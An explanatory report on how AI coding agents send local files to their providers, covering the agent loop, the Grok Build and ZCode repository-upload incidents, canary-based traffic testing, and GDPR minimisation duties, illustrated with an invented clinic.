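# Data minimisation duties for AI tools that upload local files to their providers

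## How AI agents send local files to a provider

An AI agent on a personal computer is software in which a language model plans steps and carries them out, for example by reading files and running commands. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot to write and repair code. The files are on the user's machine, but the model usually runs on the servers of a company, the provider, and can work only with text that reaches those servers. So when an agent reads a file, it usually sends the file's contents to the provider.

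Data minimisation, a principle of data-protection law, requires an organisation to limit personal data to what its purpose needs. The principle is awkward to apply to an agent because nobody specifies in advance which files a task needs. The model's requests determine that one at a time during the task. Rules on what may leave the machine therefore have to start from how those requests work.

### The agent loop

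Engineers call the software around the model a harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses, Claude Code and Codex among them, and found the same basic cycle in nearly all. The smallest, Mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python: a loop, one tool that runs shell commands, and a list of messages that only grows. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes OpenAI's version, which goes like this:

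1. The user types a task. The tool adds standing instructions, a list of the tools that the model may call and a note of the current folder, and sends all of it to the provider.
2. The model's reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file.
3. The tool runs that command on the user's machine and appends the output to the text it has already sent.
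4. The tool sends the whole text again. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a reply contains no further request.

A model turn consists of one request and its reply, and the context is the text the model receives in that turn. In Bolin's example, the model replies with a command to run, `cat README.md`, and the next request to OpenAI includes that file's contents. Even the first request can contain personal details. In the same example, it includes a folder path that begins with `/Users/mbolin`.

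In this design, a program on the user's machine copies each output into a message at step 3, and the provider never accesses the disk directly. This is why a limit on the user's machine can work.

Step 4 means that the tool sends the same content many times. Suppose a job takes 20 model turns and each request adds 2,000 tokens (word fragments) to the one before. The last request carries 40,000 tokens, but the 20 requests together carry 420,000. A file that the tool reads after the fifth turn is sent fifteen times. The repeats give the provider no new information, but any of the fifteen copies may end up in a log. OpenAI's interface has an option to refer back to an earlier response, which would reduce the repetition but requires the provider to have stored that response. Bolin explains that Codex resends the content instead, partly because some customers have zero data retention, a provider's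 undertaking not to store prompts and replies after answering (usually with exceptions).

A long job can also exceed the amount of text that the model accepts. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Part of this version is an encrypted item that the user cannot read, so the user cannot see whether it still contains a password from a file read early in the job.

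### An invented clinic

In this hypothetical example, a firm makes booking software for clinics. Its repository, the folder that holds the code and its version history, contains 2,000 files. An automated test of date-handling code starts failing, and a developer tells an agent to fix the problem. The fix requires six source files, the password to the staging database (a practice copy of the live system) and one malformed row in a file of 1,200 real patient records. The password is one of four live secrets in the settings file `.env`. The version history also contains a key that someone deleted from the current files.

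Exposed secrets can be replaced, but exposed personal data cannot. A secret is a credential, such as a password, API key or access token, that gives access to whoever holds it. If one is exposed, the firm can replace it so that the old one no longer works. A clinic cannot replace a patient's medical history, and the patient has no say in how a developer fixes a test.

Confidential business data are the third kind, and the hardest to recognise. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) lists private source trees and unreleased features, alongside credentials, among the contents of coding agents' messages. A password often has a recognisable format, whereas an internal function name looks like any other function name. When Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured leaks for *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, they could find credentials with a pattern scan. To count private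 names, they had to take everything the agent had seen in files, error traces and command output, and subtract a list of names known to be public.

In a plausible run at the clinic, the agent first runs the failing test, and the error message prints the malformed row. This sends the provider one patient's record, which the fix needs. Next the agent searches the project for dates in the same format. Every patient record contains a date of birth, so the search returns 1,200 lines from the patient file along with the code. Then the agent opens `.env` for the staging password and gets all four secrets in the file. No attacker was involved and no step was foolish. A human programmer might well have typed the same commands, but the output would not have been sent to a provider.

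In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) tested a model on 70 real bugs whose known fixes touch several files. The model got one attempt at each, without running any code. It received either those files whole, about 25,400 tokens on average, or little beyond the parts that the known fix changes, about 6,900 tokens. Cutting nearly three quarters of the text did no visible harm. The model repaired 19 bugs with the whole files and 25 with the trimmed ones, though Sam-Bodden does not claim that the difference is significant, and the trimmed text also revealed where to edit.

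Sam-Bodden knew the right fix beforehand, but the clinic's agent does not know which six of the 2,000 files matter and finds out by looking through others. Some over-reading is therefore part of the job, and a rule against every unneeded read would prohibit the search itself. This does not justify including the 1,200 patient lines, because a search for date-handling code does not need to cover patient records.

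### Routes off the machine

Model turns are the only route that a tool with a remote model needs. They can carry both files that the model requests by name and the output of commands. A tool can check a file name against a list before it opens the file, but command output is much harder to predict. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, every match from a text search is added to the context even if the agent never opens the file, according to Microsoft's *How Copilot understands your workspace*. Developers can exclude files from search with `.gitignore`, a list of files for version control to skip, but Copilot bypasses that list when the user has an ignored file open or has selected text in it. Copilot's agents can also read any terminal window open in the editor, a feature that GitHub (2026) announced in May. If the clinic's developer has looked up a patient in such a window, the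 agent can read the result even though it is not in any file.

Code indexing can send files to the provider before anyone asks about them. The tool makes the project searchable, typically by turning pieces of code into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for similar passages. If the provider's servers do that work, the tool has to upload the code first. Copilot has a feature that uploads workspace files for indexing when a project is stored outside GitHub. GitHub leaves it off by default, and in a business account an administrator has to enable it.

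The code editor Cursor also used to index this way but stopped in 2026. Its staff told Alphayellowcat, in *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, that models had become good enough at plain text search, which runs on the user's own files, and that Cursor no longer computes or stores embeddings of users' code. Barbaste and colleagues found no embedding search over code in any of the eleven systems they studied, though these did not include Cursor or Copilot. This route seems to be becoming less common. Copilot is the large exception, as GitHub extended its search by meaning to all workspaces this spring. Even when a tool searches locally and keeps any index on the user's machine, it still sends the matches to the provider in the next model turn.

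A snapshot upload is a packaged copy of the whole project, which the tool sends separately from the model turns, regardless of which files the agent reads. The researcher cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, found that one coding tool did this even after an instruction to open no files. At the clinic, such a package would contain all 1,200 patient records, and `.env` as well if anyone had ever put it under version control. It would also contain the deleted key, since a package with the version history includes old credentials, as The Hacker News pointed out.

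As documented, usage reporting is the least intrusive route. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes Claude Code's metrics as covering speed, reliability and patterns of use, with no code or file paths. Claude Code sends internal error messages in separate reports, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that the tool first removes file paths, email addresses and text matching known patterns for secrets. Both types of reporting are on by default for customers who use Anthropic's own service and off by default for those who access the model through a cloud company such as Amazon.

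Some AI agents also store session records. Claude Code writes its transcripts to the user's disk as plain text and keeps them for 30 days unless the user changes the period. Copilot in Visual Studio Code keeps a local database of messages, replies and the paths of files it touched. It can also copy this history to the user's GitHub account, though this is off by default. When copying is on, the editor filters out the secrets it detects, but Microsoft warns users in *Save, sync, and query session history* not to rely on the filter to catch everything.

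A session record stored locally can still be uploaded later. Claude Code sometimes follows its satisfaction survey with a request to share the session. If the user agrees, the tool uploads the transcript and the raw session log. It redacts known key patterns but leaves file contents as they are, so the clinic's patient rows, already sent in the model turns, would be sent again and kept in a store with its own retention period.

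### Sending, keeping and training

Whether a tool sends data, whether the provider keeps it and whether the provider trains a model on it are separate questions. They are easy to confuse because a setting with "privacy" in its name may control any one of the three. When a consumer tells Anthropic not to use their sessions to improve its models, the standard retention period also falls from five years to 30 days, but Claude Code still transmits whatever it reads. Microsoft notes that turning off Copilot's session sync does not affect requests to the model. Turning it off also does not delete sessions already synced. In Grok Build, the tool that cereblab tested, switching off "Improve the model" did not stop the repository upload.

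Providers combine storage and training terms in different ways. GitHub keeps an index of a customer's repository but undertakes not to train on it. Under zero data retention, the provider receives everything but undertakes to store almost nothing. Whether a provider keeps a user's code can also depend on what counts as keeping it. Before Cursor dropped indexing, its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* said that the plain text of code ceased to exist after the request, but that embeddings, file names and hashes (short fingerprints of the contents) might stay in Cursor's database.

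Even if a consumer declines training, Anthropic reserves the right to train its safety team's models on sessions flagged for safety review. If a consumer allows training, the material can include the entire related conversation. For the clinic's developer on a personal account, that would include the search results as well as the question about a date.

The order of the three questions about sending, keeping and training matters for anyone writing rules, because a provider cannot keep or train on files it never received. A limit on sending therefore also limits the other two, while a promise about training doesn't restrict sending or keeping. With some effort, users can record what leaves their own machines, but keeping and training happen on the provider's servers, where outsiders mostly have to rely on what the provider tells them. Using decrypted traffic, cereblab could show that the company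 had accepted and stored the files, but it made no claim about whether the company had trained on them.

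## Finding out what leaves the machine

A user can find out what a coding agent sends by intercepting its traffic. In July 2026, cereblab tested Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI (now part of SpaceX), this way, using one Mac, a free interception program and some fake passwords. The method also works on other agents, and a clinic software firm could use it before giving any tool access to patient records.

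### How to run the test

1. Plant canaries. A canary is a unique fake value in a file. If the value turns up in the captured traffic, the tool sent that file. The tester uses a throwaway project with no real data and puts a different value in each file.
2. Intercept the traffic with a local proxy, a program that stands between the tool and the internet. Agents encrypt what they send, so the tester first tells the computer to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy can then decrypt each request, record it and pass it on.
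3. Separate the routes by address. Model turns, file storage and usage reporting often go to different ones.
4. Compare the amount sent on each route with the amount the task needed.
5. Change one privacy setting and run the same task again. Do this for every setting.
6. Repeat the whole test after each update.

Most mistakes in this test make a tool appear to upload less than it does. At the clinic, one canary belongs in a source file that the fix needs, because if that value is missing from the traffic, the capture has failed. Others belong in `.env`, in the patient file, in a file that the prompt tells the agent not to open, and in a file that someone committed and later deleted, which tests whether the tool also uploads the version history. The fake password should have the format of a real one. The one cereblab used did not, so the test could not rule out that Grok Build removes keys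 whose format it recognises. The tester also has to unpack archives before searching them, because a plain text search will not find a canary inside a compressed file.

A proxy records only the traffic that passes through it. For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Chaser Systems tested seven coding tools between July and September 2025. Some components ignored the editors' proxy settings, so the firm confined each tool to an isolated environment that routed its traffic through the proxy. cereblab at first measured only one Grok Build process, found less than 1 MB of outgoing traffic, and concluded that the large archives never left the machine. But a separate process handled uploads, and some went straight to Google's servers. cereblab retracted the claim after capturing the decrypted traffic.

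Some programs accept only their provider's own certificate, which defeats this method. Grok Build did not, but another provider could block the test this way unless it had a duty to permit testing.

Traces on the user's own disk are easier to get but prove less. The security vendor grith logged every file that Claude Code and Codex opened during a small task. Such a log cannot show what an agent sent, because a local search may open 2,000 files and return three lines. An emptied upload queue doesn't prove that files were sent either, since, as cereblab points out, Grok Build's queue emptied whether an upload succeeded or the tool dropped it.

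For the fourth step, total traffic is a poor measure of model turns because the agent resends its context each time. Counting distinct content is fairer. The clinic's tester would compare the distinct content with six source files, one password and one malformed row.

Tests of a tool's settings can mislead. Environment variables on one developer's computer overrode two lines in Grok Build's configuration file that would otherwise have stopped uploads. The developer, who writes as wetlink, mistakenly reported in a comment on cereblab's findings that the tool ignored those lines. Blocking an address can also change the behaviour under test. When Chaser Systems blocked the address to which Google's Gemini CLI sends usage reports, the volume of attempted reports grew about 150-fold, to almost twice that of the model requests, probably because the tool kept retrying.

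### The Grok Build test

cereblab tested version 0.2.93 with an ordinary consumer account. In one run the agent read a project whose `.env` file held two canaries, and both went to xAI unaltered. They went by two routes: in a model turn, and in an archive of the session that the tool sent to a separate storage address. In a control run, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and read nothing, and no canary from the unread file appeared in the model turns. A tester who looked only at model turns would have passed the tool at this point, at least on unread files.

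For the next test, cereblab filled a 12 GB repository with random data, which does not compress, and ran Grok Build in it. The model turns carried about 192 KB. In the same session the tool sent 5.10 GiB to the storage address, nearly all of it in 73 pieces of about 75 MB, and the server accepted every piece. cereblab stopped the capture while the upload was still running, so the test proves that the tool uploaded at least 5.10 GiB, but not that it uploaded the full 12 GB.

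The ratio between the two routes is about 27,800 to one. The model turns carried only 192 KB, which Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) described as what the coding task required. But the ratio does not measure how much a task needs, because the server refused four of the five model requests after the free account reached its usage limit, and a bigger repository would have produced a bigger ratio. The ratio does show that the upload did not depend on what the model read, since 192 KB cannot hold 5 GiB of files. The upload did not depend on the model working either, since 76 of the 83 successful storage requests came after the server began refusing model requests.

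The size of an upload alone does not show which files it contains, so cereblab planted a canary in a real project of 47 files, told the agent not to read or open any of them, and captured an upload of about 152 KB. The upload was a Git bundle, a single file that packs a repository with its version history. Running `git clone` on the bundle recovered the whole project, including the file with the canary. The same test on a second, unrelated project gave the same result.

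cereblab ran this test with "Improve the model" switched off. That setting did not control uploads: xAI's server was still sending the tool a separate one that read `trace_upload_enabled: true`.

The captures show that Grok Build packaged and sent whole repositories and that xAI's server accepted them. A file list that the tool prepared names a Google Cloud storage area as the destination. None of this shows that anyone at xAI read the code or trained a model on it. cereblab did not test whether the tool also uploaded files on a project's ignore list.

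Other users' reports suggest that the problem was not confined to one machine. wetlink, running the identical program, found 339 log entries for repository archives queued for upload, and one of those sessions covered a user's entire home folder. These entries are evidence that the program packaged the archives, but not that it sent them. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes another user who ran the tool in a home folder and reported seeing it upload "my SSH keys, my password manager database" and everything else there.

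### xAI's response

On 13 July the uploads stopped. cereblab ran the same 0.2.93 program six more times and recorded no storage requests. The Hacker News reported that xAI's server was now sending the program the setting `disable_codebase_upload: true`. The developer Peter Dedene saw the same setting on another account. In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely describes how Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, also traced the halt to a remote switch.

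A remote switch reaches even users who never install updates. But CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* noted that xAI could reverse it at any time, and a separate analysis found the upload code still in version 0.2.99.

xAI responded first on X. It said that it never stored code or session data for enterprise teams with zero data retention, and that other users could type `/privacy` to turn off retention and delete data already synced. cereblab tested that command and found that it governs what xAI keeps and does not block sending. Later release notes for the tool, which Tech Dev Notes tracks, likewise state that `/privacy` does not touch the trace-upload setting.

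Musk promised that all user data uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". On 15 July xAI published Grok Build's source code and said that it had turned off default retention from 12 July. In a statement quoted by Willison, xAI conceded that retention had been on by default in the early beta for users without zero data retention, but said that "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected". This may be literally true, since the tool did have a local configuration line that stopped the repository upload, and wetlink found that it worked even when other settings forced uploads on. But the setup materials that cereblab checked did not mention the upload, so an ordinary user had no reason to look for a way to stop it.

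In the published code, Willison found remnants of the upload code, including a function that now only returns an error. Because xAI had released everything as a single commit (one recorded change), the repository does not show when the company added the upload or why. Musk had written that keeping some data helps with debugging. Gergely objected that version history and `.env` files are no use for that, and it is hard to see what debugging would require them by default. Axios listed what remained unclear in mid-July: how many users and which versions the uploads affected, how long xAI had stored the data, whether anyone had accessed it, and how customers could check that it was gone. On 28 July, xAI updated its documentation to explain the tool's privacy controls and a data-retention consent screen, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026).

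### How other tools compared

cereblab also tested three rivals, and The Hacker News reported the results. Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini CLI sent none while idle, but it hit a usage quota before it could finish a realistic task. There is therefore no complete result for Gemini CLI in ordinary use.

Chaser Systems' tests are older but cover more tools: JetBrains' Junie, Gemini CLI, Codex, Claude Code, Zed, Copilot and Cursor. Chaser gave each tool the same tasks on a small Python game, such as adding a leaderboard and running its tests. Codex contacted only one OpenAI address, apart from sites the tasks involved, and transferred less than a third as much data as Junie or Gemini CLI. Claude Code made by far the largest model requests, most of them 200 to 300 KB, because it called more tools and included longer instructions. Junie's prompts included the contents of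 the current file and the full paths of recently viewed ones.

Claude Code also sent the most usage data. With default settings, it made almost a thousand reporting requests in one run, totalling 2.4 MB. Chaser Systems published one of the reported events. It recorded the agent's use of its folder-listing tool, the six milliseconds this took, the user's operating system and terminal, and account and organisation identifiers. It contained no code or file paths, which agrees with Anthropic's documentation, but it ties each action to an identifiable account.

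These results are more than a year old, and all the tools have changed since. The test project was so small that a complete copy would hardly show in the byte counts, and the published instructions include no canary in an unread file. The tests show only that Claude Code and Codex uploaded no repository copy in the runs that cereblab completed, which is not enough to support Gergely's July 2026 statement that Grok Build's major competitors "have never violated user trust this way".

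### ZCode

Two months later, a second tool turned out to package whole projects. ZCode is a coding agent from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. In *Inside ZCode*, ferstar (2026) describes noticing the problem while freeing up disk space. ZCode's folder contained a 313 MB encrypted archive, which a status file identified as a full snapshot of a commercial project. The status file also recorded 564 failed upload attempts.

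ferstar could not open the archive, but ZCode had left an unencrypted list of the snapshot's contents on the disk. It named 42,411 files. Git's own folders made up 86.6% of the data, including 196 MB of cached large files and 102 MB of version history.

By taking the program apart, ferstar worked out how the upload ran. ZCode requests permission from Z.ai's server, which returns upload credentials and a public key that can lock data but not unlock it. ZCode compresses the project, encrypts it with a one-off key and locks that key with the public one. It then sends the package directly to Alibaba Cloud storage, which notifies Z.ai. Only Z.ai holds the private key needed to unlock the package.

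The canary test fails if the tool encrypts files itself before sending them over an encrypted connection. A proxy would remove only the connection's encryption, so a search for the planted values would find nothing even if the whole project had been uploaded. The tester would have to rely on the destination, the size of the request and the file list on the disk.

Because only the server can use the key, Z.ai could read any archive that reached it, but this does not show that anyone did. ferstar believes the key's only purpose is to let Z.ai read the code whenever it wants, but a service that generates documents from uploaded code would have to decrypt that code anyway.

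ZCode's visible settings were no more helpful than Grok Build's. *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, reports that ferstar traced two relevant switches through the code. One controlled only training, and the other controlled only whether the server indexed what it received. With both off, ZCode still packaged and uploaded files whenever the user was logged in. Its filter for key files did not cover the version history. After ferstar deleted the 313 MB archive, ZCode rebuilt it within half an hour.

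That archive never left ferstar's machine. Stan (2026) reported in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* that ZCode had uploaded it, but corrected this two days later in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (2026). Determining whether ZCode uploaded anything else requires separate evidence. Four reports say it did, two of them relayed by Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026).

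| Who reported it | What they found | Account in |
|---|---|---|
| ferstar | A snapshot of a public repository, with 538 files and about 15 KB in size, reached the server | Stan |
| Feng Ruohang, a developer | Snapshot records for four projects, at least one with a marker that ZCode writes only after the server confirms receipt | 虎嗅网 |
| The maintainer of ZCode WebUI, a community project | Snapshot files for 12 projects, with 10 uploads that the server had confirmed and two encrypted files that it had not | Novaknown |
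| A user writing in Z.ai's public feedback forum | Alibaba's storage accepted uploads although the snapshot-indexing setting was off | Novaknown |

A marker in a local file, such as Feng's, is weaker evidence than the copy that cereblab recovered from captured traffic. But the reports agree, and Z.ai acknowledged that uploads could happen and had affected some users. It is safe to conclude that ZCode sent some repositories and that the storage service accepted them. None of the reports shows that a person at Z.ai read the code or that the company trained on it.

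Z.ai apologised on 18 September, the day ferstar's analysis appeared. According to 凤凰网's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026), Z.ai attributed the uploads to a code-indexing feature that was on by default at launch. The feature supported session recovery, reverting to earlier versions, and Repo Wiki, which writes project documentation. Generating a wiki page could trigger an upload, and Z.ai said it destroyed the data as soon as the page was ready.

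虎嗅网 pointed out that this left much unexplained. ZCode took a snapshot before each prompt, whether or not the user wanted a wiki. Its documentation said that the wiki does not read version history, yet Git's folders made up most of the archive. ZCode's release notes of 16 September listed improved memory use for repository snapshot uploads. Its engineers must have known about the uploads to improve them, so the uploads can hardly have been an accident. The entry disappeared from the release notes after the story broke.

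On 21 September Z.ai announced larger changes. Version 3.14.0 removed Repo Wiki and the code that made and uploaded snapshots, and the company published ZCode's source code. ferstar confirmed that the upload code was gone, but found only two commits in the repository, so its development history is hidden, as Grok Build's is. Li (2026) reported in *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap* that Z.ai was also preparing a zero-data-retention option for its model platform.

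Z.ai also brought in two outside assessors and published their findings in a statement, which *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源* reproduces (杨, 2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found no data in the storage area ZCode had used. The security company NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the storage area and everything in it, and found no remaining function in version 3.14.0 that could send out snapshots or files. Z.ai said in the same statement that it had kept no user code and had never trained on any.

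The assessors' findings on the new version are useful, but their findings on deletion are less so. An empty storage area in late September does not confirm the claim that Z.ai destroyed each upload immediately, because the company could have cleared it the day before. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) noted that the full audit reports had still not been published, nor had any information on whether anyone had accessed or decrypted the data earlier.

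### Why one clean capture is not enough

If a capture contains no canary, that result holds only for the conditions of the test. The provider can change some of those conditions without the user noticing, as xAI did on 13 July. Feng found that ZCode also depended on its server. It requested upload credentials at every prompt and took a snapshot only if the server granted them, so a tester whose account received none would have seen no snapshot being taken.

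Test results also depend on the account and the task. A test on an enterprise account with zero data retention is weak evidence of what a tool uploads from a developer's personal subscription, as is an idle test like Gemini CLI's of what it uploads during real work.

More runs help less than one might expect. If a tool uploads a repository in a random fraction of sessions, six sessions without an upload would rule out, with 95% confidence, only fractions above about 39%. Ruling out anything above 1% would take about 300 such sessions. If a remote switch controls uploads instead, the sessions are not independent, and six under the same server setting are closer to one observation than to six.

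Reading a tool's source code can reveal upload functions that no test triggered. This works only if the published code matches the program that users install, and only until the next update. A firm that approves a tool based on a traffic capture should therefore record the date, version, account type, settings and task, and test again when any of the last four changes. It also needs to test periodically, because a change on the provider's servers may not affect any of the recorded details.

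wetlink's published test script for Grok Build has two features worth copying. It reports a failure when it cannot observe the local block working, so a broken test does not pass as a clean one. It also reports a failure if xAI's remote setting is all that is stopping the upload.

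## What data-protection law requires before a file is sent

A traffic capture can prove that an agent sent a patient's record, but not that sending it was unlawful. In the EU, that depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The UK kept its own version after Brexit, and the provisions that matter here are nearly the same in both. Before letting an agent send a file, an organisation has five questions to answer:

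1. Does the file contain personal data?
2. Who decides why and how to use those data (the controller), and who only acts on the controller's behalf and instructions (a processor)?
3. What is the purpose of sending the file?
4. Is there a legal basis for doing so?
5. Is each item in the file necessary for the purpose?

The order matters. Nobody can judge whether an item is necessary without knowing the purpose, and the controller sets the purpose.

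### Personal data in a repository

Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable living person. The clinic's 1,200 patient records qualify, as do a folder path containing the user's name and the names and email addresses that Git stores with each commit. Nearly all repositories contain some personal data, though most of their contents do not relate to any person.

The GDPR protects some categories of personal data, such as health data, more strictly than others. A clinic booking counts as health data even if it mentions no diagnosis, because the GDPR's preamble includes information that people give when they register for health care.

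Replacing patients' names with codes may help. In *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment covered in Finlay's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the EU Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. They remain personal data for the firm that can reverse the codes. The provider would also need to have no other means of identifying patients, and it would have one if the agent's next search returned the table linking codes to names.

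The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so someone who asks an agent to sort family photographs at home needs no legal basis, even if the photographs show other people. The exemption does not cover the company that supplies the service. Whoever ran Grok Build in a home folder may have been exempt, but xAI could not rely on that exemption. The clinic's developer is not exempt when working from home, because fixing booking software is not a household activity.

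The exemption leaves a gap in protection for people who appear in someone else's files. In a December 2026 statement on agents connected to email and messaging, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) noted that a user's correspondents are unlikely to know an agent can read their messages.

### Who is responsible for the patient file

In the clinic example, the clinics are controllers because they decide whether and why to hold patient records. The software firm is their processor, and an AI provider that the firm brings in is a sub-processor. Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, takes a similar view in its February 2026 guide for organisations, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. It treats a company that supplies an agent as a service, and handles personal data within the customer's own processing, as a processor. By contrast, if a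 hospital's agent sends treatment details to an insurer so that it can pay for the care, both organisations are controllers.

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the firm may bring in the provider only with the clinics' prior written authorisation. If that authorisation is general, the firm must tell the clinics about each new sub-processor so that they can object. The contract must bind the provider to the firm's own duties, which include acting only on documented instructions, keeping the data confidential and secure, deleting or returning the data at the end, and allowing audits. A developer cannot meet these conditions by installing a tool and accepting its standard terms.

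A personal subscription is worse because the firm has no contract with the provider, and the provider may reserve the right to use sessions for its own purposes. A processor that starts setting its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. The AEPD gives retraining language models as an example. It accepts that such further uses can be lawful, but expects the original controller to monitor them. It is hard to see what would entitle the firm to give patient records to a company that sets its own purposes.

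If xAI kept Grok Build users' repositories to debug its own product, as Musk's remarks suggest, it was probably a controller for those copies. Article 25 of the GDPR would then have applied to it directly. The article requires controllers to build data protection into their systems and, by default, to process only the personal data needed for each specific purpose. This duty covers how much data they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. Uploading whole repositories by default would be difficult to defend under that rule.

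Article 25 of the GDPR binds controllers, but the regulation's preamble merely encourages software makers to help them comply. A company that only makes a tool can therefore release it with poor defaults without breaching Article 25, and the customer has to correct them.

The AEPD expects controllers to map the data flows, naming every outside party and its role. Where the impact on people warrants it, the AEPD also recommends gathering evidence beyond the formal paperwork, for example by running tests and studying incidents at other organisations. Captures like cereblab's are evidence of this kind. Because online services often change their terms unilaterally, the AEPD says controllers should review the terms throughout a tool's life, not just when they adopt it.

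Patients also have a right to know who receives their data, so if using an agent adds a recipient, the controller has to tell the patients. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) states that 72% of decisions by the supervision teams at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) involved transparency problems. The DPC has told companies that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand. Updating a documentation page, as xAI did in July, would therefore not make up for an earlier failure to inform people.

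### Purpose and legal basis

Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not then use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The clinic's patients gave their details to book appointments, so the clinic has to consider whether using those details to fix the booking software is compatible with that purpose.

The EU Court of Justice considered a similar question in 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, had copied customers' details into a test database after a server fault and had not deleted it when the tests ended. The Court held that using the data to test and correct errors could be compatible with the purpose it was collected for, since customers' contracts depended on a working system. But keeping the copy after the tests breached Article 5(1)(e), the storage-limitation rule, which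 lets organisations keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires.

This suggests that the clinic firm's problem began before anyone installed an agent. The firm may once have had a good reason to copy real records into the repository, but it had no reason to leave them where every later search could find them. Invented patient records would work just as well for most tests, and sending them to a provider would raise none of the five questions.

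The purpose also has to be narrow enough that someone can check whether a file is needed for it. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agentic AI, that organisations could define purposes so broadly that they cover every potential operation. The AEPD adds that using an agent is not a purpose in itself. "Finding out why the date test fails" would therefore be a good description of what the clinic's agent is for, but "making developers more productive with AI" would be too broad.

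The controller also needs a legal basis. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six, including consent, performance of a contract and legitimate interests. A processor normally relies on the controller's basis. According to the AEPD, a controller that hands an existing task to an agent needs no new basis if the agent does the same processing. Its example is an agent that takes over travel booking from an employee, runs inside the organisation and uses the same services. The clinic's case is different because the agent sends the patient's record to another company, which a programmer reading it on a screen does not do.

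Any additional processing needs its own legal basis. To rely on legitimate interests, the controller must identify the interest clearly and show that the processing is necessary for it and that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not override it. Processing health data also requires an exception to the general ban in Article 9. One exception covers the management of health-care services under a duty of professional secrecy. Repairing a booking system plausibly fits this exception, at least for the one record that breaks the system.

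Consent would be a poor alternative. The ICO doubts that organisations can easily obtain valid explicit consent for an agent's use of sensitive data unless people have a genuine choice. A patient who only wants an appointment has little reason to consider how a supplier debugs its code, and it would be impractical for the developer to contact 1,200 people before running a search.

### What counts as necessary

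The minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. It applies to each item, so a good reason to send one patient's record does not justify sending another's.

The AEPD illustrates this with an organisation that wants to know whether one of its employees is on an event's guest list. An agent could download the whole list, which would process everyone else's details too, or it could ask the organiser about that one name. Similarly, the clinic's agent could use a short program on the developer's machine that checks all 1,200 dates of birth and reports only the one it cannot read.

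The AEPD also applies the principle to each operation within a task. When an agent answers email, the step that checks a message's grammar does not need the recipient's name. The step that sends the message needs the name but has no need to analyse the text. At the clinic, the model needs to see the malformed date and not whose date it is. Applied to everything that the agent sent, the test comes out like this:

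| What the agent sent | Personal data? | Necessary for the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Six source files | Hardly any, apart from programmers' names in comments | Yes |
| The malformed patient record | Yes, health data | The date is, but the name and other details are not |
| The other 1,199 records | Yes, health data | No |
| The staging password | Usually not | The test needs it, but the model does not need to see it |
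| Three more secrets in `.env` | Usually not | No |

The AEPD proposes three measures to get closer to this result. The first is a need-to-know policy, which lists the services and data stores that agents may use for each kind of processing. A policy for debugging would leave out the patient file. The second is a catalogue that tags whole files or single fields, so that the organisation knows where its personal data are. For emails, reports and other material without a fixed format, the AEPD suggests software that finds and labels personal data automatically. The third is a filter that can inspect data in transit between an agent's steps when those steps involve outside parties. Even if the policy had failed to exclude the patient file, such a filter might have detected a search result with 1,200 dates of birth.

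A controller could adopt these measures, but the GDPR does not prescribe any of them by name. The AEPD gives no figures for how much personal data automatic labelling or filtering would miss. Its underlying advice, which is easier to apply, is that controllers should configure agents not to rely on "brute force" in the volume of data they use.

The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access to give agents. Many wanted an organisation or user to choose in advance what an agent may access for a specific purpose. Some of them suggested widening that access once the system had proved reliable. Others preferred to give agents a wider variety of information from the start, with controls, because context helps an agent perform better and personalise its results.

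Choosing files in advance fits the requirement that data be limited to what is "necessary" well, but the clinic's developer cannot list the exact files before the search. If the developer guessed and left out the faulty file, the data might not be "adequate", which Article 5(1)(c) also requires. The developer can still choose by kind of data, allowing source code anywhere in the project and excluding the patient records.

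The Court of Justice has not accepted in other contexts that data is necessary just because it improves the result, as the case for wider access assumes. In January 2025 it considered a French railway company that made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when buying tickets online so that it could personalise its messages. The Court held that the company did not need the title for this, since it could use a neutral greeting. In October 2024 the Court had ruled that Meta could not use all the personal data it held to target advertising without limits on time or type of data, however useful the data might be.

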